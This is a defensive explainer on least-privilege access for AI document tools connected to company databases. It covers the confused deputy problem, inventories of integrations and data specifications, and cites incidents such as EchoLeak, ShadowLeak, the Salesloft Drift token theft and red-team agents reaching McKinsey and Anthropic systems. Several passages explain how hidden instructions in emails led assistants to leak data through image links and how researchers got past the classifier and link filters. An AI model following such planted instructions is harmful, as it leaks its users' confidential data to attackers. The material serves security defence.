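# Least-privilege access for AI document tools connected to company databases

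## How an AI document tool reaches company data

A document tool is software that uses an AI model to draft or fill in documents such as proposals, reports, datasheets and contracts. The model comes with no record of a company's own products or customers, so companies connect the tool to their core database, the system that holds their authoritative records, including their intellectual property. The connection saves people a lot of copying, but it also tends to let the tool read far more than any document needs, and anyone who gains control of the tool can read just as much. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The rule is about fifty years old, but the way AI models fetch data makes it more important and harder to apply.

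Security researchers mostly call these tools "agents". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agentic computing" for AI models that work on computer systems on people's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A document tool with a database connection fits that description, even if it only produces PDFs.

### The coatings example

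A hypothetical industrial coatings company has 40,000 formulation records in its core database. Each record has 120 fields, which cover drying time and coverage as well as raw materials, proportions and process settings. Only 2,500 of the records belong to released products, and the other 37,500 describe unreleased work. The company's document tool drafts 200 customer proposals every working day, and each needs 14 fields on 3 released products.

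A programmer built the connection for a pilot by creating a service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) and giving it permission to read the whole formulation table. The programmer then saved the account's credential (a key, password or token that proves a request is authorized) in the tool's settings. Microsoft describes a similar case in its security advice on agents, where a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick, then widens the role as the work grows and rarely revisits it.

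### One proposal, from request to file

A salesperson wants a proposal for a customer who is repainting a bridge. The data takes this route:

1. The salesperson types a request naming three products and attaches the customer's specification. The document tool puts both into the model's context, which is the text the model works from, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of the tools available to the model.
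2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request for other software to read or change something outside the model.
3. The tool's ordinary software, the part that is not a model, picks up the call and attaches the service account's credential.
4. The request goes to the database's API, the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. The API checks the credential and turns the request into a query.
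5. The core database runs the query with the service account's permissions and returns the matching record.
6. The software adds the record to the model's context. Steps 2 to 6 repeat for the other two products.
7. The model writes the proposal text, and the software lays it out and saves the file.

The tool call in step 2 is a small thing. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a common standard (MCP) for connecting AI models to tools and data, the heart of a call is a tool name and some arguments. For the bridge it might look like this:

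```json
{ "name": "get_formulation", "arguments": { "product_code": "MX-410" } }
```

The model's request contains no password, and the model doesn't need one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits the request, the application's code queries the database, and the result returns to the conversation. This helps anyone who has to secure the connection, because there is always conventional software between the model's request and the company's data, and that software can be set up to reject requests.

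If the API returns whole records in step 6, all 120 fields enter the model's context, although the proposal needs only 14. They also stay there. In the loop that Anthropic documents, the application sends the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result back to the model together, and repeats this for each further call. When the tool fetches the second product, the application therefore sends the first product's proportions to the model again. If an outside vendor hosts the model, each of these requests sends the formula outside the company's own systems. The finished proposal may contain none of the formula, so a reviewer who reads only the proposal would not know it had been sent.

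### Authentication and authorization

The API's credential check in step 4 is authentication, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization is a separate matter. One definition in NIST's *authorization* entry amounts to checking that a particular entity has approval for the action it requests. A correct password identifies the requester but doesn't establish whether they may have a particular record for a particular purpose.

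In the coatings company, the service account authenticates successfully every time. The database then authorizes the query based on what the service account may read, which is everything in the table. Neither step involves the salesperson. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request, and that a check at the database's end can often use only the identity of the credential holder. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, under authority that a user has lent it, or under some mix of the two.

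A credential's reach is everything it can read or change, whether or not the task needs it. Even if the coatings tool has fetched only released products for a year, its reach is still 40,000 records.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege, one of its eight design principles for protecting stored information. Every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The main argument for the rule is that it limits the damage from an accident or an error, even when no one is malicious. It also shortens investigations. If a formula turns up at a competitor, the company has to examine every program that could have read it, and under least privilege there are fewer of them.

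The companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a dependable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change in the meantime. For the coatings company, the system must check each of some 600 product lookups a day (200 proposals, 3 products each), not just when the tool connects in the morning.

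Each principle is weak without the other. A narrow permission is only a written policy unless something enforces it, and even a diligent check will approve every request if the permission is to read everything. Applying both principles requires an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse or alter the call. Surapani and colleagues insist that this software be outside the model. Telling the model in the prompt to look up only released products is useful because it reduces the number of bad requests, but it doesn't block any.

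### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a program whose authority was wider than its user's. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

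The obvious repairs all fail. If the compiler refuses every file in its own directory, it will sometimes refuse a person who has legitimate access there. If it refuses the billing file by name, somebody must update it whenever a new sensitive file appears. Hardy stressed that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user give the compiler a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so that a user without permission would have no capability to give.

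The document tool can end up in the same position as the compiler. If a salesperson at the coatings company is allowed to see only released products, a direct query for a formula still in development would fail. But when the salesperson asks the document tool for it, the tool's software sends the call with the service account's credential, and the database returns the record because that account is allowed to read it. Every component has worked as its builder intended. The salesperson may not have meant any harm, since a mistyped product code could lead to the same result.

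So the document tool would be a confused deputy even if its model were flawless. The model adds a difficulty that Tymshare didn't have. Hardy's user had to run the compiler and type a file name, but Surapani and colleagues observe that with agents the improper request can arrive inside a document, an email or a tool's response. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message includes a request for payment. A second agent, which isn't told that the task is read-only, makes the payment with a valid credential, benefiting someone who never had an account on the system.

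### Prompt injection

This is called prompt injection. Someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. SQL injection is an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands separate from the form's contents. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so only their content distinguishes them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that anyone will ever fully cure the problem, and advises designers to assume the worst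 case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. At the coatings company, the attack would come through the customer's specification, which an outsider wrote and which the tool reads in some version 200 times a day.

Surapani and colleagues accept that models trained to rank their instructions propose fewer unauthorized actions, but this training doesn't guarantee that they propose none. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, and note that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre issued jointly with five partner agencies, treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language model they are built on.

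A rule of thumb that makes the design problem easier is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C credits the rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Read strictly, it means a tool with a customer's specification in its context should have no more access than the customer. A proposal tool can mostly still look up what it needs, since the 14 fields are going to the customer anyway, but it can't access the other 106 fields or the unreleased products.

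### What ordinary software doesn't do

Companies connected programs to databases long before language models existed. A mail-merge program with a broad service account also breaks least privilege, but this rarely caused much trouble, for reasons that no longer hold.

A conventional program contains a fixed set of queries, so someone can read the code, list the fields it uses and grant access to those. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect composes a new one for each task. Their example is a browser agent that is asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project and then to summarize it. The right permissions change with each request the user types. The Model Context Protocol similarly describes its tools as "model-controlled" because the model can discover and invoke them based on the context and the user's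 prompt.

This is a serious research problem for a general assistant, but it seems much less serious for a document tool. The coatings company doesn't have to infer a policy from each salesperson's wording, because it already knows that a proposal needs 14 fields on 3 released products. Although the model chooses its calls at run time, the company can decide beforehand which calls could be legitimate.

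Text can also steer the model, whereas a mail merge just copies the characters in a customer's letter. A builder can't simply switch this off because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent often has to follow instructions it finds while working. For example, it has to read a tool's description to learn how to use the tool. The coatings tool must likewise take direction from the customer's specification to know that the bridge needs a coating that withstands salt.

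The connection also makes it much faster to read records in bulk. An employee who opened one formulation record a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 83 working days to get through all 40,000, and a colleague would probably notice. If the API returns 500 records per call, a program needs 80 calls. The model's context may not hold all the records at once, but the program can work through them in batches. The tedium of opening records by hand protected the formulas for years, though nobody designed it as a safeguard, and the connection removes that protection.

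The natural response is to have a person approve each tool call, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human should always be able to deny one. At the coatings company, this would mean around 600 confirmations a day, nearly all for harmless lookups. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. The protocol also requires whoever runs the server behind the tools to validate inputs, limit the rate of calls and implement "proper access controls", but it leaves the company to decide which controls are proper for its own data.

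## Tracing the routes from the tool to the core database

Before a company can narrow a document tool's access, it has to find out what the tool can reach, and the people responsible may not know. The coatings company's programmer created the service account and so knows about it. But a sales manager may since have connected the tool to the customer records, and somebody in marketing may have linked a different AI tool to the shared drive. An inventory lists all these connections. Compiling one is dull, but several well-known incidents began with a connection that would have looked worrying on such a list.

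### The inventory

An integration is a standing connection between the tool and another system. The inventory has a row for each one, and someone has to do the following:

1. List the integrations, looking from both ends. The tool's settings page shows the connections that its administrators set up. The administrator pages of the database, file store and email system show which outside programs have access, including programs that individual employees approved.
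2. Record the credential that each integration uses, whose account it belongs to and when it expires.
3. Find out who stores the credential. If the company rents the tool as an online service, the answer is usually the vendor. Check test systems and old pilots too.
4. Work out the credential's reach from the permission settings, then sign in with the same permissions and confirm it. The tool's usual activity is no guide.
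5. List all the text the tool reads that somebody outside the company could have written.
6. List everywhere the tool's output can go. This includes the model's vendor, log files, and any link or image that a program opens automatically.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend a similar exercise for AI assistants: mapping how data flows, including malicious inputs and unintended ways out, and treating each new data source as a new place to attack. So whenever anyone connects something, the inventory needs a new row and the existing rows need to be checked again.

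Suppose the coatings company finds four connections:

| Connection | Credential | Stored in | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation table | Service account's key, with no expiry date | Tool's settings | Reads 40,000 records of 120 fields each |
| Customer records | Sales manager's token | Tool's settings | Reads everything the sales manager can |
| Shared drive | Programmer's token | Tool's settings | Reads and changes every file the programmer can |
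| Hosted AI model | Key to the vendor's API | Tool's settings | Reads no company systems, but receives whatever the tool sends |

The third row is probably left over from the pilot, when the tool only had to save PDFs in one folder and using the programmer's own account was the quickest way to do it. The "Stored in" column shows another problem, since anyone who obtains the tool's settings gets all four credentials.

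Untrusted text and output don't have columns because they apply to the whole tool. Whatever the tool reads can end up in the same context, so a line hidden in a customer's specification could lead the model to use any of the connections. The coatings tool reads specifications and probably also customers' emails that salespeople have pasted into the customer records. Its output goes to the shared drive, the model's vendor and the customer.

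### Theft of tokens that a vendor stores

Online services often connect to each other through OAuth, a standard in which a customer approves a connection once and the vendor receives tokens to use in place of the customer's password. Access tokens typically expire soon, but the vendor can exchange a longer-lasting refresh token for new ones, so the connection can run for months without anyone signing in. A vendor with a thousand customers may therefore hold a thousand sets of tokens, and anyone who steals a set can use it to make the same requests as the vendor.

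This happened to customers of Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, a system where companies keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, describes an attacker who used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The thefts began as early as 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August.

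Tyler McLellan, who co-wrote the report, explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attacker access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. His co-author Austin Larsen told the press that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The two descriptions may be compatible, since Google was counting organizations that the attacker might have affected and Salesforce has a very large number of customers.

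The exported records included accounts (the victim's customers), opportunities (possible sales), users (people with logins to the system) and cases (support requests). The attacker counted the records of each type before retrieving data. The user data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles.

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud services and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People sometimes paste such things into support requests. Permission to read support requests can therefore give access to other systems, and the reach column should note when a data source is likely to contain passwords. At the time of the report, Google's incident responders hadn't seen the stolen credentials used in any of their current investigations.

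On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, which stopped the attacks. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. The attacker had deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, so victims could investigate what data had been taken. Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself, which had accepted the tokens because they were valid.

The attack also affected some customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce, contrary to what Salesloft initially indicated. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration. The attacker had used them on 9 August to access email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organizations. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the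 platform as potentially compromised.

A company can only follow that advice if it knows which tokens those are. For this route, the inventory needs to record who stores each credential and what other credentials the same party stores. The coatings company would see from its four rows that a break-in at one place means replacing every credential.

The email part of the case also shows least privilege working. The attacker could access only the accounts specifically set up to work with Drift, not others in the same organization. Customers could do little to prevent a theft from Salesloft's systems, but they had some control over what the stolen tokens could access.

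An attacker reached the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, through an AI tool used by a single employee. Vercel (2026) traced the April 2026 incident to a compromise of Context.ai, a third-party AI tool. The attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then entered a Vercel environment and decrypted environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. Vercel describes the variables as "non-sensitive", but it also had to notify a small number of customers that the attacker had compromised their accounts.

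An inventory that starts from the company's official document tool could easily miss a case like this, which is a good reason to also check the list of programs with access to the email system and the file store.

### Hostile text in a document or email

An attacker with a stolen token does not need the model. In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that leads the tool to use its own credential.

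EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts emails, summarizes documents and answers questions from a company's files. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed it from public material. An outside attacker sent an employee an email that looked like normal business but contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with other relevant material. The model followed the hidden instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

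Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a browser rule to allow images only from approved addresses. The researchers who found the flaw got past all three. The email's wording didn't trigger the classifier, the filter missed one way of writing a link, and one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward requests to other sites.

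Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

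Microsoft's fix closed this route out, but the underlying weakness to prompt injection remains. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips that style of link and embedded images from incoming external content, and that the patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the organization in certain contexts.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As with EchoLeak, a hostile email led Copilot to collect data from the user's inbox and place it in a link, but the user had to click the link to send the data, which EchoLeak did not require.

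A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could again cause the assistant to send inbox data to an attacker's address. But the request came from the AI service's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and a fix followed in early August, with no evidence of a campaign against real victims. The inventory of where output can go therefore has to cover requests from the vendor's servers as well as from the company's network.

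To find this route in an inventory, someone has to read three entries together: the untrusted text the tool takes in, the data it can access, and the ways it can send data out. For Copilot, these were incoming email, the employee's files, and images that load automatically. None of these is alarming alone, because the product is meant to use email and files, and hardly anyone thinks of displaying an image as sending data.

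Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. This seems right, though they ran no experiments and compared defences only in theory. The coatings company can't adopt that rule, because its tool has to read the customer's specification to write the proposal. But Reddy and Gujral also note that "the AI can only exfiltrate what it can see," and the company has more control over what else is in the context.

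Data can also leave the coatings tool by a simpler route than any in EchoLeak, because the finished proposal goes to the customer who supplied the specification. If hidden text in the specification led the model to include a few raw-material proportions in a technical appendix, the salesperson might well send the file, and blocking outside links and images wouldn't prevent that.

### Flaws in the tool and the software around it

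Some software gives access to anyone who sends the right request, so an attacker needs neither a stolen token nor a misled model. The case closest to a document tool involves Filevine, whose platform law firms use for confidential files. In October 2025 a security researcher found an interface on a Filevine system that answered requests without requiring a credential. The response contained a token with full administrator access to a law firm's entire file store at Box, an online storage service. The researcher searched the store for the word "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results, stopped testing and informed Filevine.

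*How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), the researcher's own account, dates the report to 27 October and Filevine's confirmation of the fix to 21 November. The researcher praises the company's response and adds, after talking to Filevine, that the problem affected only one law firm and a non-production instance (a system outside the main service). That makes the incident much smaller, but the researcher also describes the token as live and the files as the firm's current ones, so the "non-production" label would have done little to reassure the firm's clients.

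The interface should have required a credential, and its token should have permitted much less. The interface seems to have been built to recommend folders for a project. If its token had only allowed listing folder names, the missing credential check would have exposed only those names. The questions for the inventory are which of the tool's interfaces accept requests without a credential, and whether any test system holds a credential to real data.

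McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, had a comparable flaw. Over 43,000 employees use Lilli for work including client research and document analysis, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. The security firm CodeWall pointed an autonomous AI agent at it on 28 February 2026. According to the timeline in CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026), the agent found a SQL injection flaw it could exploit without a credential and began exploring the production database. CodeWall told McKinsey the next day, and McKinsey was patching by 2 March.

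It is less clear how much data was at risk. McKinsey said that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, didn't publish the exact payloads, so its account is harder for outsiders to check. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, concludes that this was an ordinary application-security problem in an AI product and didn't involve tricking the model. This matters to anyone approving a document tool, because a vendor can do everything possible about prompt injection and still leave a database open through a decades-old type of flaw.

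The software that links models to tools can also have flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported in November that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol. In controlled experiments, its researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Fixes were available for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still awaiting fixes. The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. A company that uses such software should record which product and version each connection uses, so that it knows which warnings apply.

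The weak program may also have nothing to do with AI. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, and that they did so under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems. Cathedral's draft report says the data it reached included pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

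Anthropic confirms the access but says it was limited to some sales, HR and IT systems. It says Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (a model's trained parameters). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a business product. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off the access the same day, and that it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

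*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the Washington Post's fuller account of the dispute. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications, breaking some of the testing programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it followed good research practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic acknowledges that the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside applications connected to company systems are a challenge for everyone, and that Anthropic could have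 managed its suppliers better.

Neither side has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how serious the access was or whether Cathedral kept to the rules. But both sides agree that the way in was ordinary business software, which is what matters for an inventory. The coatings company might have a label-printing program that reads the formulation table through an account somebody set up years ago. If that account can read all 40,000 records, restricting only the AI tool leaves the formulas exposed. So the company should also start at the core database and list every account that can read it, along with who installs security fixes for the program behind it. The list should also include who can switch each account off, since Anthropic evidently needed to do that.

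### Files shared too widely

Data can also leak without an attacker or a flaw. Reddy and Gujral describe Copilot as able to read the emails and files that its user can open. This rule is sensible and largely avoids the confused deputy problem, but it relies on the permissions being right, and in most companies they reflect years of people sharing things in a hurry.

A chemist at the coatings company might share a folder of trial results with all staff so that a few colleagues can read it before a meeting. Nobody changes the setting afterwards. For years this doesn't matter, because no one in sales knows the folder exists. Then a salesperson asks the document tool for a paragraph on salt resistance. The tool searches the shared drive, finds excellent results for an unreleased coating and quotes them, and the proposal goes to the customer. Nothing in the access log looks unusual, because the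 salesperson had permission to read the folder.

The coatings company's actual arrangement is worse, because its tool searches the shared drive with the programmer's token. Any salesperson can use the tool to search whatever the programmer can open, which may include folders that were never shared with sales.

Published incidents are a poor guide to how common leaks like this are, because outsiders would rarely hear about one and the company itself might not notice. A company can learn more by testing its own files. A tester signs in with an ordinary salesperson's permissions and searches for words that should find nothing, such as "salary", "password" or the code names of unreleased products, then repeats the search with the document tool's credential. In the Filevine case, searching for one word was enough to reveal how much the token exposed.

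When a search turns up something it shouldn't, the company should correct the permission on the folder itself. Telling the tool to ignore the folder leaves it open to every other program and person with the same access. Correcting years of careless sharing takes time, though, and the coatings company can't delay its proposals until that is done. In the meantime, it can have somebody check what is in the folder of finished proposals, then replace the programmer's token with one that opens only that folder.

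## Deciding which data each document needs

The coatings company knows from the inventory what its document tool can read. To decide how much of that access to remove, it also has to know what data its proposals use. Proposals make much the same statements about every product, so somebody can read through the template and list them.

### From a template to a data specification

A data specification lists the fields that one type of document may use and the form in which it may use them. To write one, somebody has to do the following:

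1. Collect the template and a dozen or so finished documents, since salespeople add things that the template doesn't mention.
2. Write down every statement about a product, a customer or a price.
3. Find the field behind each statement. If there isn't one, either a person supplied the fact or somebody made it up, and it's worth knowing which.
4. Decide whether the document needs the exact value or whether a range or a pass mark would do.
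5. Ask whoever owns the field to approve its use.

Five of the coatings company's 14 fields might look like this:

| Statement in the proposal | Field | Form needed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Touch dry in 4 hours at 20°C" | Drying time | Exact value | Technical service |
| "Covers 8 square metres per litre" | Coverage | Exact value | Technical service |
| "Passes the salt-spray test you specified" | Salt-spray result | Pass or fail | Test laboratory |
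| "Solvent content is below the legal limit" | Solvent content | Below the limit or not | Product safety |
| "Comes in 5 and 20 litre tins" | Pack sizes | Exact value | Sales |

The third row shows why step 4 is useful. If the customer's standard requires 1,000 hours of salt spray and the coating lasted 1,430, the proposal only has to state that the coating passed. It can leave out the exact result, which would be useful to a competitor.

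However, a pass mark hides much less of the result if the tool can choose the mark. Suppose results are whole hours from 0 to 4,095. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so the tool can find the exact figure with 12 questions (2¹² = 4,096). The company should therefore fix the marks in advance, using the durations in its customers' standards. With four fixed marks, the tool can learn only which of five bands the result falls in, however many questions it asks.

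The owner of a field should be someone who understands what its data could reveal, which usually rules out the programmer who built the connection. The owner of the formulas should also review all 14 fields together. Density, solvent content and solids content may each be harmless alone, but a good chemist with all three could start to narrow down the recipe.

Each type of document needs its own data specification. The EDPB's *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), guidance from the EU's data protection board, gives the example of a bookshop whose order form requires an address even for e-books. The owner replaces it with two forms, and only the one for printed books has an address field. Similarly, a contract may need payment terms that a datasheet doesn't, and a single specification for both would give each document the other's data.

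A specification must also include any fields that the tool uses to choose products but never prints. The coatings tool needs no such fields, because the salesperson names the three products in the request. If the company later wants the tool to pick coatings itself, someone will have to decide which fields it may search.

### Fields that must never leave

The specification leaves out 106 fields. Many of them, such as the shelf where a sample is stored, would do little harm if a customer saw them. But some fields must never leave the company, and these should be marked separately. Someone will eventually ask to add a field to the specification, and the person approving the request may not know that the field holds a process setting.

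The coatings company should mark the fields for raw materials, proportions, process settings and costs. It should also mark every field of the 37,500 unreleased records, including the product names, since a name such as "MX-900 Marine" reveals a plan. A machine manufacturer would mark its unpublished designs. Entering the context of a model hosted by an outside vendor has to count as "leaving".

A proposal needs a price, which the company may calculate from its costs, but ordinary software can do that calculation and give the AI tool only the price. Free-text fields are harder to classify because employees can type anything into them. A "Notes" column might include a chemist's comment that cutting the hardener by a fifth stopped the cracking. Unless someone is prepared to read all the notes, the company should mark the whole column as sensitive.

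Some of the data may belong to other people, such as the composition of a resin that a supplier might have disclosed in confidence. ZwillGen's *MCP Servers Raise the Stakes for AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's advice on connecting AI tools to company systems, recommends identifying partner-owned data and checking contracts for limits on its use. PYMNTS's *MCP Server Access to Corporate Systems Raises Legal Issues* (2026), a report on that advice, notes that many of these contracts were written without AI in mind and that some may prohibit using the data this way.

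If the model can read everything, searching its output for secrets may not catch them all. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can summarize a secret in seconds into a form that looks nothing like the original. That warning concerns deliberate theft, but a model can also paraphrase a formula in ordinary use, and a search for the original figures would miss it.

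### Counting the exposure

Multiplying records by fields gives the number of values that the tool can read under different permissions:

| Access | Calculation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,000 × 120 | 4,800,000 |
| All records, 14 fields | 40,000 × 14 | 560,000 |
| Released products, all fields | 2,500 × 120 | 300,000 |
| Released products, 14 fields | 2,500 × 14 | 35,000 |
| One proposal | 3 × 14 | 42 |

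Limiting the tool to 14 fields on released products cuts exposure by a factor of about 137. The remaining 35,000 values are still over 800 times what one proposal uses, but the company can't easily predict which products a salesperson will ask about next. The company also tells customers most of these values anyway.

The count is useful for showing a manager how excessive the pilot's access was, but it is a poor guide to harm because it weights every value equally. Giving the tool all 120 fields on released products only removes about 94% of the values but still exposes the formula of every product the company sells. Giving it 14 fields on all 40,000 records leaves nearly twice as many values but exposes no formulas. This second option would still reveal the names and performance of unreleased products, but most coatings companies would probably prefer that to exposing their formulas.

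One formula can matter more to a company than a million addresses, because a competitor can buy addresses, while the formula may have taken years to develop. The people at those addresses, or a regulator, might rank the two losses differently. The company should therefore separately count the values the tool can reach that must never leave the company. That count should be zero, and limiting the tool to 14 well-chosen fields on released products meets this target. A database view can enforce the specification by showing an account only chosen rows and columns.

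### What the model's vendor receives and keeps

A specification also limits what the company sends to the vendor that hosts the model. Alteryx's data-analysis software is one example. According to Alteryx's *Data Security in Export Options, AI Suggested Use Cases, and AI Assistant*, when a user generates an email or presentation from a preset report, the software sends the model only the findings shown in the report's summary, plus settings such as audience, tone and length. The model can therefore write "sales rose 8% in the north" without receiving the underlying sales records.

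Other features of the same product send different data. When Alteryx suggests uses for a customer's real data, it sends the structure of the datasets and "randomized sample values". The statement doesn't define "randomized", so a careful buyer would ask whether the samples include real values. The writing assistant sends the report's content or the passage the user selected. A company should therefore approve each feature separately, bearing in mind that findings can themselves be sensitive, such as a finding that its largest customer is about to leave.

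The vendor may then keep what it receives. OpenAI and Anthropic's *API and data retention* set out these terms for programs that use their models through an API:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; the Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | Not kept by default, but 30 days for the Fable and Mythos 5 series |
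| Uploaded files | Until deletion | Until deletion or a set expiry |
| Prompt caches, which save reprocessing repeated text | Up to 24 hours, encrypted | In memory until the cache expires |

Retrieved records are part of the prompt, so the second row applies to them. In 30 days, or about 21 working days, the coatings tool drafts 4,200 proposals and looks up 12,600 records, five times the number of released products. If each lookup returns all 120 fields and the vendor keeps prompts for 30 days, the vendor could at any time hold the formulas for most of the products the company sells. With the specification in force, the same logs would contain drying times and pack sizes instead of formulas.

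Both vendors offer some customers "zero data retention", but some data may still be retained. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and excludes uploaded files and its MCP connector from the arrangement. Its API won't necessarily block a request that uses an excluded feature, so a programmer could move the company's data outside the arrangement without noticing. At OpenAI, data sent to an outside MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy. OpenAI also keeps data past its 30-day deletion period when the law requires it.

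Data can also be stored outside the conversation. When a developer asks Anthropic's API to enforce the exact format of tool calls, the API caches the format's definition separately for up to 24 hours after its last use. If the coatings company lists its permitted product codes in that definition, it should leave out the unreleased ones.

These terms change often. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described an OpenAI test of automated misuse detection that preserves zero retention. OpenAI now documents that option, which requires customers to provide their own storage, but it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models after written notice. Anthropic has a comparable option for eligible organizations, but its own pages differ on the default. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*,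 the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while according to the developer page, it doesn't keep conversations at all for most models. A buyer should have the contract state the retention terms for the particular model and features it will use.

### Trade secret law

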